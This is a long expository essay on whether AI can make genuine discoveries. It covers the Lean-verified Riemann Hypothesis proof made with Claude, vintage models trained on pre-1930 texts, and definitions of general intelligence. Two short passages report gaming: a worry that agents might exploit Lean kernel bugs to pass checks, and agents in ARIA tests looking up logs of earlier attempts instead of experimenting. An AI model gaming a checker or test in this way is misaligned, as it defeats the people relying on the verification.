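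The positions of the zeros control how evenly the primes are spread. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and a standard smooth formula estimates 78,628, which is 130 too many. If the hypothesis is true, the error here cannot exceed about 550, and in general it can grow only a little faster than the square root of the number up to which primes are counted. Mathematicians had proved many theorems by assuming the hypothesis or a generalised form of it.

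Alpöge posted his Lean code on 20 November with a four-page note. According to the Hindustan Times, he began from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting, where arithmetic wraps round at a prime. For example, the equation y² = x³ + 1 has 11 solutions among the 49 possible pairs of x and y when arithmetic wraps round at 7. One would expect about 7 solutions. Under the counterpart of the Riemann Hypothesis, the count can differ from 7 by at most 2√7, or about 5.3, so the error is at most about the size of a square root, as it is with the primes.

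Stepanov's method constructs a polynomial that is zero many times over at every solution. For example, (x − 2)³ is zero three times over at x = 2. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counted with repetition, so if it is zero ten times over at each solution, there are at most ten solutions. One can check the repetition by taking derivatives. In the example above, (x − 2)³ and its first two derivatives are all zero at x = 2.

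Whole numbers behave like polynomials in many ways, with primes corresponding to factors such as x − 2, but whole numbers have no derivative. Alpöge says he found a substitute for it, a chain of transformations called theta lifts. A theta lift turns one automorphic form into another with a different type of symmetry. Automorphic forms are functions whose symmetries resemble the repetition of a sine wave but are much richer.

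The chain had to have a definite length. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that Claude suggested the square root of X, a quantity in the argument. If X were a million, the chain would have a thousand links. CzechCrunch calls this the key idea, but IBTimes UK says that the importance of the method cannot be judged from that detail. Choosing such a length can be a routine adjustment or the step that makes the rest of the argument work, and the note does not give enough of the argument to tell which it was.

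Alpöge writes that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end, and that he is not yet an expert in the parts it worked out. Those parts involve automorphic forms of higher rank, meaning forms with larger groups of symmetries. His description of them comes from a machine-written summary, and he warns in a footnote that the description "might make zero sense". The work took about six weeks, from 6 October to 16 November.

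### What the checks established

The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities issued a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), on the Lean community blog. Mathlib is a shared library of mathematics that volunteers have written in Lean. The statement certifies that the hypothesis is formalised correctly, that the code compiles, that it proves the hypothesis as formalised, and that the proof is valid. The Mathlib Initiative and the Lean FRO, the organisation behind the language, endorsed it.

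The first point guards against the trouble with definitions described above. Alpöge did not write the statement himself. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had already described a formal version in Mathlib, which specialists have examined carefully. The statement is that if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. Checks with two independent tools showed that the formal version is identical to the theorem at the end of Alpöge's code.

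Andrew Sutherland of MIT published details of his checks as they ran. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files compile without errors and that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. One independent checker accepted the whole proof in 28 minutes, and another, con-leche, took 3 minutes and 15 seconds. The proof took six weeks to find but only minutes to check, the same asymmetry as in factoring 8051.

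Lean relies on a small program, the kernel, to check every step of a proof. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models became very good at finding software bugs in 2026, and that people briefly found a cluster of them in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. Some users then worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of proving what it was told to prove, much as models find unintended ways to score well in reinforcement learning. Breitner has not seen an agent do this unless asked to. He still wrote con-leche, a checker that comes with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it cannot accept a false proof.

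Because this many separate checkers agree, the theorem is very unlikely to be false. The joint statement covers only the original Riemann Hypothesis. Sutherland's checks also cover a generalised version for one family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions, but not the versions for other functions that mathematicians also call the "generalised Riemann Hypothesis".

None of the checks shows who had which idea, or whether any idea was new. The joint statement looks forward to explanations of "the new ideas in this proof", but Lean would also have accepted a proof with no new ideas.

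### Whether the ideas are new

In March Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at the University of California, Los Angeles, had said he was fairly sure that a proof would require someone to create a new type of mathematics or discover a connection between two previously unconnected areas, according to Understanding AI. In Boden's terms, the first is transformation and the second is an unusually deep combination. Either would be hard to dismiss as stitching recorded passages together. But this was a prediction, and a proof of 17 million lines could in principle reach the result by applying known techniques thousands of times.

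Mathematicians' comments so far point towards a connection. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that early reviewers see the core idea as carrying methods from the Weil conjectures over to the whole numbers. The Weil conjectures, which mathematicians finished proving in the 1970s, generalise the statement about y² = x³ + 1. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile told Scientific American, before the checks were complete, that a correct proof that people understood would complete a partial dictionary between branches of mathematics, "something like a Rosetta Stone" (IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*).

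Mathematicians had hoped for such a transfer for decades, so the aim was not new, though the means may be. If the chain of theta lifts works as Alpöge says, the central idea is a combination, and by his own account he came up with it. Claude would then have contributed the length of the chain and a large amount of exploration in a field that its human partner had not mastered. That is far beyond what the narrow sense of premise 3 allows, but it is not evidence that a model has changed the rules of a subject.

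This reading could easily change. According to Understanding AI, the proof is too long and rough to tell yet whether it contains ideas that apply elsewhere. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has circulated a draft explanation of its methods. By December, however, no journal had published a complete human-readable account. Alpöge expects others to simplify the argument massively soon. A short version would show much more clearly which steps matter, and perhaps whether Claude supplied any of them.

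Some mathematicians object that a proof nobody understands is worth less than it appears. James Maynard of Oxford, another Fields medallist, welcomed the solution with excitement but was a little disappointed that AI had produced it, and he pointed out that nobody yet understands the whole argument. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof one does not fully understand, according to a newspaper report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*

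De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and define a proof as something that people can share and follow, and that gives them insight. They concede that the proofs mathematicians write are often incomplete and contain small mistakes. On their definition, the Lean code is not a proof. A reader can accept this definition without concluding anything about the model, because it concerns what mathematics is for, whereas premise 3 concerns where the steps came from. A step can be new even if people can't follow it.

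The complaint is old. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map by having a computer check nearly 2,000 cases, and many of their colleagues disliked the proof. But Appel and Haken understood why those cases were sufficient, and the computer did only the routine part. Alpöge says the machine did some of the parts of his proof that he cannot yet explain.

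Mathematicians' choice of problems also reflects the value they place on understanding. Students at Caltech had planned a competition in which 100 teams would use AI to work on open problems, and several thousand people signed a letter against it. Quanta Magazine reports that after Tao and a Caltech professor, Sergei Gukov, brought the two sides together, the organisers decided to look for new proofs of old results instead, starting with results whose existing proofs are long and hard to follow. One of these proofs fills a whole journal issue from 1963. A new proof of a known theorem does not establish a new truth, so if such proofs are worth having, much of what mathematicians mean by novelty lies in how a result is proved.

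On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford released a 900-page draft proof of the same hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome who had worked on it for almost 12 years without AI. Conrad, who was Masullo's doctoral adviser, says the draft takes a completely different approach and is credible, with no major gaps. Mathematicians are still checking it. If the proof holds up, they will be able to compare the new ideas Masullo needed with any that Claude and Alpöge needed.

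### How much the human contributed

Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, described the partnership as a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. Marcus similarly said that an exceptional mathematician had steered the work. An attempt in August gives some idea of how much steering may matter. Anthropic asked an unreleased research version of Claude to try the Riemann Hypothesis, and it failed but produced a new result about the zeta function. Anthropic said this showed how models can extend the reach of mathematicians' ideas. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* judged the result a significant advance on a related problem but no progress on the hypothesis.

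Three months later, with Alpöge choosing the direction, Claude helped to prove it. His guidance may explain the difference, but the model may also have changed, and he did not say in his note which version he used. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to give the same model the problem many times, both with and without his guidance, and nobody outside Anthropic can do that at present.

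Almost all the public information about who did what also comes from Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, the company whose model he was praising. Anthropic had floated on the stock market the day before. He called the timing "horrible" and said that the cynical interpretation is false. Head Topics' *Who is Levent Alpöge, the reclusive genius behind AI’s math conquest?* reports that he does not speak to journalists. The note's figure of more than 250,000 pages for a machine-written draft spread worldwide before he said that it had been a joke and apologised. His word is therefore the main evidence for how the work was divided, though the theorem does not depend on it.

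Forecasts made before the announcement are one check on hindsight. Weeks earlier, Tao had suggested perhaps 2050 as the date for an AI-assisted proof. Superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting competitions, had given only a 10% chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. So well-informed people did not already regard the result as within reach of recombination, and a critic who now calls it recombination is using the word more broadly than before.

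### A perfect checker and a fixed question

The proof is the best single piece of evidence so far against the strong reading, on which fitting to data limits a system to the human record. A system trained largely on that record helped to produce a correct argument that nobody had written, including parts that its human partner could not have produced at the time. The proof is a rearrangement of axioms only in the wide sense of the word, which also covers human proofs.

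The result is weaker evidence about what deep learning can do by itself. Lean is a conventional program with explicit rules, the type of component that Marcus wants to add to neural networks, and Zenil and colleagues name a proof checker as an example of the outside criterion that a model cannot supply for itself. Lean contributed a great deal here. Even with only one mistake per million lines, a proof of this length would contain about 17, but the checker locates each one, so the model can repair them one at a time. Few other subjects have a comparable checker, so nobody would know where the mistakes were in a legal argument or company plan of the same length.

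The system also did not have to choose its question. Riemann posed it in 1859, and it was always clear what would count as an answer. The proof is therefore no evidence about the ability to choose a question or to notice that a definition is wrong, which METR's recent tests suggest models still do poorly. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Working from fixed axioms also involves no surprises from outside mathematics. Scientists have to cope with surprises and with evidence that is wrong or missing, and they sometimes have to give up the concepts they used to pose the question.

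## Rediscovery by models trained on old texts

Unlike the Riemann Hypothesis, a new scientific theory rarely comes with a fixed question or a perfect checker, and scientists may need decades to decide whether it holds up. Past theories are easier to judge because scientists know which ones survived. Researchers have therefore proposed training a model only on texts from before a discovery, giving it the evidence scientists had at the time, and seeing whether it makes the discovery. This is perhaps the most direct test proposed so far of whether deep learning can do more than reorganise existing information.

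### The Einstein test

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on texts up to 1911 could discover general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) repeat his question in *Introducing talkie*, their announcement of a model trained on texts up to 1930.

The computer scientist David Harel and four colleagues have turned the idea into a procedure, which they call the Einstein test. A committee of experts picks a past breakthrough and collects what people knew before it, leaving out everything later. A testing team tells the system which problems puzzled scientists then, taking care not to point to clues that look important only in hindsight. Other experts act as research assistants and supply the result of any experiment the system asks for, provided that scientists of the period could have done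 it. The system passes if its answer is formally equivalent to the historical theory, or better. Harel and colleagues leave open how much time it should get and how many breakthroughs it must reproduce.

The research assistants change what the test measures, because a system that can request experiments gathers new data. Premise 2 would not apply to such a system, even in Shannon's sense.

On the narrow reading of premise 3, a model of any size should restate the theories of its time, or at best patch and combine them. A clean success would therefore refute that reading for science as well as mathematics. On the scaling view, a large enough model should succeed, but nobody has said how large. On both views, a small model should fail.

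### The models so far

Several researchers have built models of this kind, often called vintage models. Michael Hla trained one on texts from before 1900 to see whether it could work out quantum mechanics, according to AI Productivity's *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?* He also made a version with a cutoff of 1905, just before Einstein published special relativity. On the model's page, mhla's *GPT-1905*, Hla writes that it has information about Hendrik Lorentz's theory of the electron but not about relativity or the photon. He does not claim there that it rediscovered either.

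*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which was trained on English texts from 1700 to 1913, nearly all of them books from Harvard's library. Talkie, the largest of the four models, was trained on newspapers, journals, patents and court cases as well as books.

| Model | Texts up to | Parameters | Training text | Score on ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
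| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | about 22 billion tokens | 36.7% |
| GPT-1905 | 1905 | 3.3 billion | about 40 billion tokens | not compared |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 54 billion tokens | 43.3% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | 55.8% |

ARC-Easy is a set of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren, most with four options, so guessing scores about 25%. In the same comparison by Luo and colleagues, Qwen3-4B, a modern model with 4 billion parameters, scored 77.4%. On a harder set of questions, GPT-1900 scored 23.9% and TypewriterLM 27.9%, roughly what guessing would give, so such models are unlikely to overturn the physics of their day.

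Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" of talkie on text from the web, with the same design and the same amount of computation. Some of talkie's disadvantage came from questions about later discoveries, and removing questions that made no sense for 1930 roughly halved it.

Levine and colleagues also tested the vintage models on Python programming, which talkie's texts could not contain. They showed the models a few example functions and gave them 100 tries at each new problem. The models did far worse than their modern twins, though performance improved slowly with model size. Every correct answer was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. For instance, talkie saw a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests some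 understanding of inverse functions. It is weak evidence, because a model that copied the example with small random changes might also produce the minus sign within 100 tries.

The failures of these models are even weaker evidence in the other direction. The 8-billion-parameter model that Morris and colleagues mention was trained on nearly 60 times as many tokens as talkie. Old text is also lower in quality, because software has to transcribe it from scanned pages. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions achieved only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions with the same computation. Simple cleaning of the machine transcriptions raised this to 70%.

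They estimated in April 2026 that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Today's leading models are far more capable. The test therefore limits the amount of data, which is one of the things that matter most on the scaling view, and the supply of old books can't grow. Even the largest vintage model anyone can build might fail for lack of text.

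Human performance is another reason to interpret these tests cautiously. Thousands of physicists had the same evidence as Einstein in 1905, and nearly all of them also failed to reach his conclusions. A fair test would need many attempts, but someone would then have to pick out the right theory from many wrong ones. This is much easier for a judge who already knows the answer than it was for a scientist in 1905.

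### Checking for leaked knowledge

If a vintage model produced relativity, the first suspicion would be that its training data already contained the theory. Later knowledge can get into a collection of old texts when a library's catalogue gives the wrong date, or when a modern editor adds an introduction or footnotes to an old book. Luo and colleagues note that a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 still produced the phrase "Digitized by Google".

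Developers filter out documents with anachronistic words, and remove library stamps, web addresses and publishers' details. Filtering is imperfect. When someone asked talkie who was president of the United States in 1936, it named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed laws he had signed after 1930. It could also give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany.

Questions like these can reveal leaks. If a vintage model correctly describes and dates an event from after its cutoff, it has probably seen later text. Luo and colleagues did this systematically, using 1,744 historical events that a modern model could identify and date.

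Another method measures how much events from different years surprise a model. Researchers give the model short descriptions of the events and calculate how many bits it needs to encode them, divided by their length in bytes. Events after the model's training cutoff should be more surprising. Levine and colleagues tried this with nearly 5,000 events from the New York Times. Surprise rose after 1930, most clearly for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues found a similar rise in vintage models, but much less change over time in a modern one.

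A rise in surprise does not prove that the cutoff is clean. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) tested a model of classical Chinese trained on texts up to 1840. Its surprise rose gradually, starting before the cutoff, because the court chronicles that dominate the later part of its training text stop in 1820. Surprise also rose in models of older Chinese text that had no 1840 cutoff, including one whose training collection contained the test work. The method measures how much text about each period a model was trained on, on average. A single modern footnote about Einstein would hardly change that average, but it could spoil a test of rediscovery.

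Modern information also leaks in after pretraining, when developers turn a base model into an assistant. Claude models judged talkie's answers and helped write its practice conversations, and after this training an earlier version wrote in lists, like a modern chatbot. Willison (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, points out that the chat version is therefore not purely a product of old text. Luo and colleagues reduced the problem by taking the example answers for TypewriterLM's training from old documents, allowing only words from the source passage and a short list of common function words. Claude still wrote the instructions for a first set of 1,000 answers, and people then checked them for anachronisms.

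### Testing modern models on discoveries

Modern models have plenty of data, so another approach is to test them on discoveries they can't have read about. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, has suggested using recent findings. *InquiTree* (Cui, 2026) did something close to this with 30 neuroscience papers. An agent received a paper's research question, proposed what to investigate and how, saw the results, and drew conclusions. It got hints when it went off course. All the models except DeepSeek-R1 did worse on papers published after their training cutoffs than on earlier ones.

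Cui reads this drop as a sign that the models interpolate within familiar science. That may be right, but a neuroscientist who had read nothing for a year would probably also do worse on the newest papers. The sample was also small, and companies don't always disclose their cutoffs. One model's listed cutoff was September 2025, so few of the 30 papers can have been new to it. Cui calls it an open question whether the drop reflects a real limit of the models.

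Researchers can instead disguise old discoveries. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues rewrite landmark results as puzzles without the field's own terms. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (October 2026), a paper about how to tell real discoveries from empty ones, tested an open OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters on five pairs of rival explanations. Three pairs came from the history of physics, and the researchers invented the other two. The model was asked which explanation in each pair reinterpreted the existing theory. One condition kept the original names. Another replaced every name but reported how well each explanation fitted the data, and the last removed those figures too.

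| Rival explanations | Named | Disguised, with fit figures | Disguised, without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark energy or dust dimming distant stars | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Relativity or Lorentz's ether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or ordinary crystals grown together | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Two invented pairs | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All pairs (60 trials per condition) | 87% | 48% | 53% |

The model recognised relativity even in disguise, because the theory's central formula, with the term 1/√(1 − v²), looks the same whatever the symbols are called. Excluding relativity, it was right in 17 of the 48 disguised trials that included fit figures, or 35%, while guessing would score 50%. The researchers conclude that on these episodes the model behaved as if it was recalling the answer instead of judging it.

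The invented pairs complicate that conclusion. The model cannot have remembered the history of pairs that were made up, yet it chose correctly 83% of the time when it saw the names. Meaningful names may have helped it reason, as they would help a physicist. The experiment also used only one fairly small model, and the researchers do not claim that the result holds more widely. The result supports premise 3 in its narrow sense, but only for this model and this task. A stronger model might do better, as with the altered versions of familiar problems in earlier tests.

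Tests in invented worlds avoid the problem of history, but answers could still leak. ARIA (2026), a British research funding agency, described tests in which agents had to work out the rules of hidden simulations. In early runs, some agents looked for logs of previous attempts instead of experimenting.

### What the training data allow

In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (November 2026), Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues ask how often a model can be expected to say something both new and true. They start from an old statistical result, the Good–Turing estimate. By this estimate, if 200 of 1,000 recorded statements are facts that appear only once, the next statement has about a 20% chance of being new. Earlier work had shown that a model whose probabilities match the real frequencies must produce false statements at about this rate, because it can't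 tell which unseen statements are true.

That argument assumed that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Uzunoglu and colleagues assume that some are more plausible than others, such as a chemical formula that resembles known materials. Suppose that each of these plausible candidates has a probability of being true between α and β. They prove that, among the candidates a model proposes, the expected ratio of true ones to false ones lies between

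α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β)

If the probabilities range from 10% to 50%, the model makes between one and nine false statements for each discovery. The expected share of discoveries among all its statements is at most about β times the share of facts seen once, which is 0.5 × 20% = 10% in the example above. This bound leaves out a small statistical term and a term for how far the model's probabilities are from the real ones.

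They then trained open models on data with different shares of facts that appear only once. The models proposed chemical formulas with given properties in one task and changes to DNA sequences that would affect gene activity in another. A proposal counted as a discovery if it exactly matched a result from after the model's cutoff. Models trained on a larger share of facts that appear only once consistently made more discoveries, but the effect weakened when repeated training made the models' probabilities less accurate.

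The finding supports both sides. The models reached true results that were not in their training data, which recall cannot explain. But the data limited how reliable each statement could be, and a larger model trained on the same data would not automatically have a higher limit. This doesn't limit what a model can find in thousands of attempts if the results are easy to check. Lean can check proofs, whereas checking a new material takes an experiment. The discoveries also filled gaps in a known format, which is far from developing a new theory of space and time.

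### Could anyone have induced relativity from the data?

In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that language models cannot make discoveries like general relativity. He distinguishes deduction, which draws consequences from rules, from induction, which infers general rules from many cases, and abduction, which invents an explanation for something surprising. He thinks models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but lack the kind of abduction that Einstein needed.

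His evidence is the state of physics before 1915. Newton's law of gravity agreed with almost every observation. Experiments had shown that gravity accelerates all bodies equally, to about one part in a billion. The only known anomaly was a slow drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet they called Vulcan. According to Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026), the drift was about 43 arcseconds a century, roughly one part in 12 million of the angle Mercury travels in that time. A system that learns by reducing its errors would have had almost no error to reduce, and adding Vulcan would have been easier than devising a new geometry.

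Einstein began by imagining a person falling from a roof, who would feel no gravity, and a physicist in a closed lift accelerating through empty space, who would see dropped objects fall as they do on Earth. He concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally the same. Zahavy accepts that a modern model given this principle and Einstein's other assumptions could plausibly derive the rest of general relativity. Einstein and Marcel Grossmann came close to the right equations in 1913 but rejected them because of a mistake that a systematic search might have caught.

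Special relativity had more evidence behind it, but the evidence did not settle whether it was correct. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for the effect of the Earth's motion through the ether, the substance that supposedly carried light, and found none. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts that Lorentz kept the ether by proposing that moving objects shorten in the direction of travel, which would hide the effect. His explanation and Einstein's both fitted the result, so repeating the measurement could not have favoured either, as with the two explanations of the coffee survey.

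One possible reply is that Einstein was compressing theories instead of data, by bringing gravity and inertia under one principle. Zahavy answers that Einstein got there through wrong and more complicated equations, which a system that always prefers the simpler option would have avoided. But the networks that Nanda and colleagues studied had already fitted their training sums when weight decay led them from memorised answers to an exact method. Optimisation can therefore reorganise a network when there is hardly any training error left to reduce. That method could form gradually, though, and nobody knows whether a similar series of small steps leads from Newton's theory to Einstein's.

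Old texts also contain theories that contradict each other. Zahavy concedes that a model could detect that a constant speed of light does not fit Newton's absolute time, but doubts it could find the right repair. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* lists four concepts in particle physics that theorists introduced to remove contradictions, before any experiment required them. One is the charm quark, which they proposed so that certain unobserved reactions would cancel out. The lack of an error signal in the data therefore does not rule out such discoveries. The same paper warns that current discovery systems have no formal theory in which to prove the theorems involved.

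The Mercury anomaly helped to select general relativity, though it did not suggest the theory, and it could help to select among a model's proposals in the same way. By Zahavy's own account, Einstein knew in the summer of 1915 that his draft theory failed on Mercury, and he got the right value that November. According to Science 2.0, general relativity gave this value with nothing adjusted to fit it. For a model with a 1911 cutoff, the bending of starlight that astronomers measured in 1919 would be a stronger test, because the model's training texts could not contain the result.

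The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* reports that Zahavy thinks language models can do ordinary abduction, such as matching symptoms to a known disease. The discoveries that Uzunoglu and colleagues measured seem to be of this kind. Zahavy thinks the harder kind of abduction needs something like physical experience, and he suggests world models, which are networks that simulate an environment in which an agent can act. Even if he is right, the obstacle is training on text alone. World models also use deep learning, so his argument supports LeCun's position more than the view that deep learning only reorganises existing information.

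### Does science need a community?

In the 1980s, people claimed that a program called BACON had rediscovered Kepler's laws of planetary motion. In *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, the sociologist of science Harry Collins objects that BACON received numbers that already fitted the laws, whereas Kepler first had to decide which observations to trust and what counted as a result.

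Collins accepts that computers make discoveries in closed domains such as chess, mathematics and protein folding, where scientists agree on the entities and the rules. He thinks scientists at the frontier are still working out together what to look for. In his view, intelligence belongs to groups. Nobody spoke English before there was a group of English speakers, and a scientist absorbs a field's knowledge by taking part in its conversations. A language model imitates the language that such groups have already produced. When scientists meet a problem nobody foresaw, they have to invent new language for it, and a model that isn't a member of the group cannot contribute.

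This would be a problem for the Einstein test even if a model passed it. The committee that collects the old texts has already decided what counts as evidence, which Collins considers the hardest part of the work. A pass would refute the claim that models can't make theoretical leaps, but Collins could consistently keep his objection.

His conclusion that such systems can never make a genuine discovery goes further than his argument, which applies best to a model that has only read text. A system that runs experiments, argues with physicists about the results and changes its terms in response is taking part in the community to some extent. Experiments could investigate whether it takes part enough. The history of relativity doesn't settle this, because Einstein was a patent clerk outside the universities in 1905 but had studied physics and followed its debates.

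In November 2026, Venkatesa Chandrasekaran published an 83-page preprint on quantum gravity, the unsolved problem of combining general relativity with quantum theory. He had worked on it extensively with GPT-6 Astra, using about 400 million tokens. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) reports that the physicist Jonathan Oppenheim pointed out problems that the AI had introduced, and that the mathematical physicist Peter Woit called the work a "publicity stunt". Agreement with known physics would not be enough to show that the work is correct. Science 2.0 says any such proposal would still have to be tested against data that nobody has collected yet.

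### Who made the discovery

A training cutoff controls what a model has read, but not what its users tell it. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped to discover a novel enzyme system, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*. A group in Copenhagen says that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, as the New York Times reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*

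Both statements could be true. Claude might have drawn a conclusion that the group had missed, or it might have restated what the group had told it. Only restating would be rearrangement in the narrow sense of premise 3. To find out which happened, someone would have to compare the shared findings with Claude's conclusion and run the same model again without them. Even then, a good question can contain much of the answer, which is why Harel and colleagues worry about how testers word their guidance.

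The division of labour between physicists and AI was clearer, though still debatable, in a physics result from February 2026. Andrew Strominger of Harvard and three other physicists wanted a formula for certain interactions of gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. According to Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026), ChatGPT-5.2 Pro proposed an answer, and an internal OpenAI model proved it after running for 12 hours. The physicists then spent a week checking the work by hand.

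Alex Lupsasca, one of the four, who works for OpenAI, called it the first significant discovery in theoretical physics made by an AI. Strominger said the group might have found a clever trick the next day, or might never have found one. He had deliberately chosen a problem that a joint effort had failed to solve but that physicists understood well enough to state clearly.

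## What general intelligence would require

Whether a generally intelligent system would have to choose its own problems, as Strominger did, depends on the definition of general intelligence. So does the truth of premise 4, the claim that general intelligence needs more than rearrangement.

Most definitions of general intelligence begin by contrasting it with narrow intelligence. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* gives Deep Blue as an example of a narrow system, since it beat Kasparov at chess but could do nothing else. It also quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote in 2014 about machines with "enough general intelligence to substitute for humans across the board". Beyond this contrast, researchers disagree about whether to measure success, speed of learning, or range of ability.

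### Success in many environments

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment can be a game, a maze or a bet on coin tosses. At each step it gives the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent chooses an action. The agent's value V in an environment is the total reward it can expect there, which the definition limits to 1. The universal intelligence of an agent π is

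Υ(π) = the sum over all computable environments μ of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity in bits, and each extra bit halves its weight, as in Solomonoff's method of prediction.

Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 3, 5 and 10 bits and therefore weights of 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1,024. A specialist that earned the full reward in the most complex environment and nothing elsewhere would score about 0.001. An agent that earned half the reward in each of the other two would score 0.078, or 80 times as much. Legg and Hutter rate Deep Blue very low for this reason. They point out that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it.

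The formula counts only rewards, not how the agent obtains them. An agent that succeeds by recombining old knowledge scores as high as one that succeeds equally well with a new idea, so on this definition premise 4 is false if "rearrangement" has its wide sense. The premise is more plausible in the narrow sense, because the sum includes infinitely many environments that nobody has recorded. An agent could not do well in those by recall alone and would have to learn from its rewards.

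Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because K is not computable. Legg and Veness acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) that this makes it hard to build a practical test. The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure the programs. Legg and Hutter expect this choice to make little difference for any reasonable language, but adding 20 bits to an environment's description would reduce its weight by a factor of about a million.

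Critics also question why simple environments should count for more. Legg and Hutter appeal to Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits. People asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects this appeal to simplicity. In a world that followed the longer formula, answering 10 would be a mistake.

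Hector Zenil's group has tried to turn related ideas into a usable test, SuperARC, published in *Nature Communications* in 2026. It rests on the idea that a system that has understood a sequence can compress it into a short program and use that program to predict what follows. The group reported that its own method, which combines program search with statistics, beat language models on short sequences of 0s and 1s. This result is a useful check on claims that language models infer rules as an ideal predictor would. But a method designed to find short programs has an advantage on a test that requires finding them, as it did in the group's experiment with hidden rules.

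### Efficiency in learning

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over some range of tasks. The measure has to account for the knowledge the system started with, how much practice it had, and how different the tasks are from anything it has encountered. Chollet thinks success is the wrong thing to measure, because a developer can produce skill with built-in knowledge or unlimited practice.

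AlphaGo Zero shows the difference between being skilled and learning efficiently. By DeepMind's count, it played 4.9 million games before it beat its predecessor. A person who played ten games a day for 50 years would play 182,500, about one twenty-seventh as many. The program was far more skilled than any such person, but strong human players need much less practice to become strong.

Chollet doesn't count stored answers as intelligence, so he would accept premise 4 if "rearrangement" meant recall. But a system that learned unfamiliar skills quickly by recombining what it knew would score well under his definition. The definition also doesn't require the system to choose its own goals. On both points, it is easier for deep learning to meet than his reputation as a critic suggests.

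### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet based a series of tests, called ARC-AGI, on this definition. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes the tasks in the first two versions. In each task, the solver sees two to six pairs of small coloured grids. A hidden rule, which changes from task to task, has turned the first grid in each pair into the second, and the solver has to apply the same rule to a new grid.

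For example, suppose the grids have five rows. In the first pair, a blue cell in the top row moves to the bottom row. It may have fallen, or the whole grid may have turned upside down. In the second pair, a red cell moves from the second row to the bottom row. Turning the grid upside down would have put it in the fourth row, so the cells must be falling. The solver has to infer this rule from two examples, much as a designer had to choose between "multiply by 3" and "add 4" in the toy network.

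The best general models can solve almost all of version 1 of ARC; Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% in July 2026. But much smaller networks can also do well. Cognizant trained one with 75 million parameters from scratch, only on ARC puzzles, in about four hours on a single graphics chip. With two tries per task, it solved about 76% of the public puzzles in version 1 but only about 17% of those in version 2. This gives some support to the concern in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) that such a test may measure aptitude for one type of puzzle rather than general intelligence.

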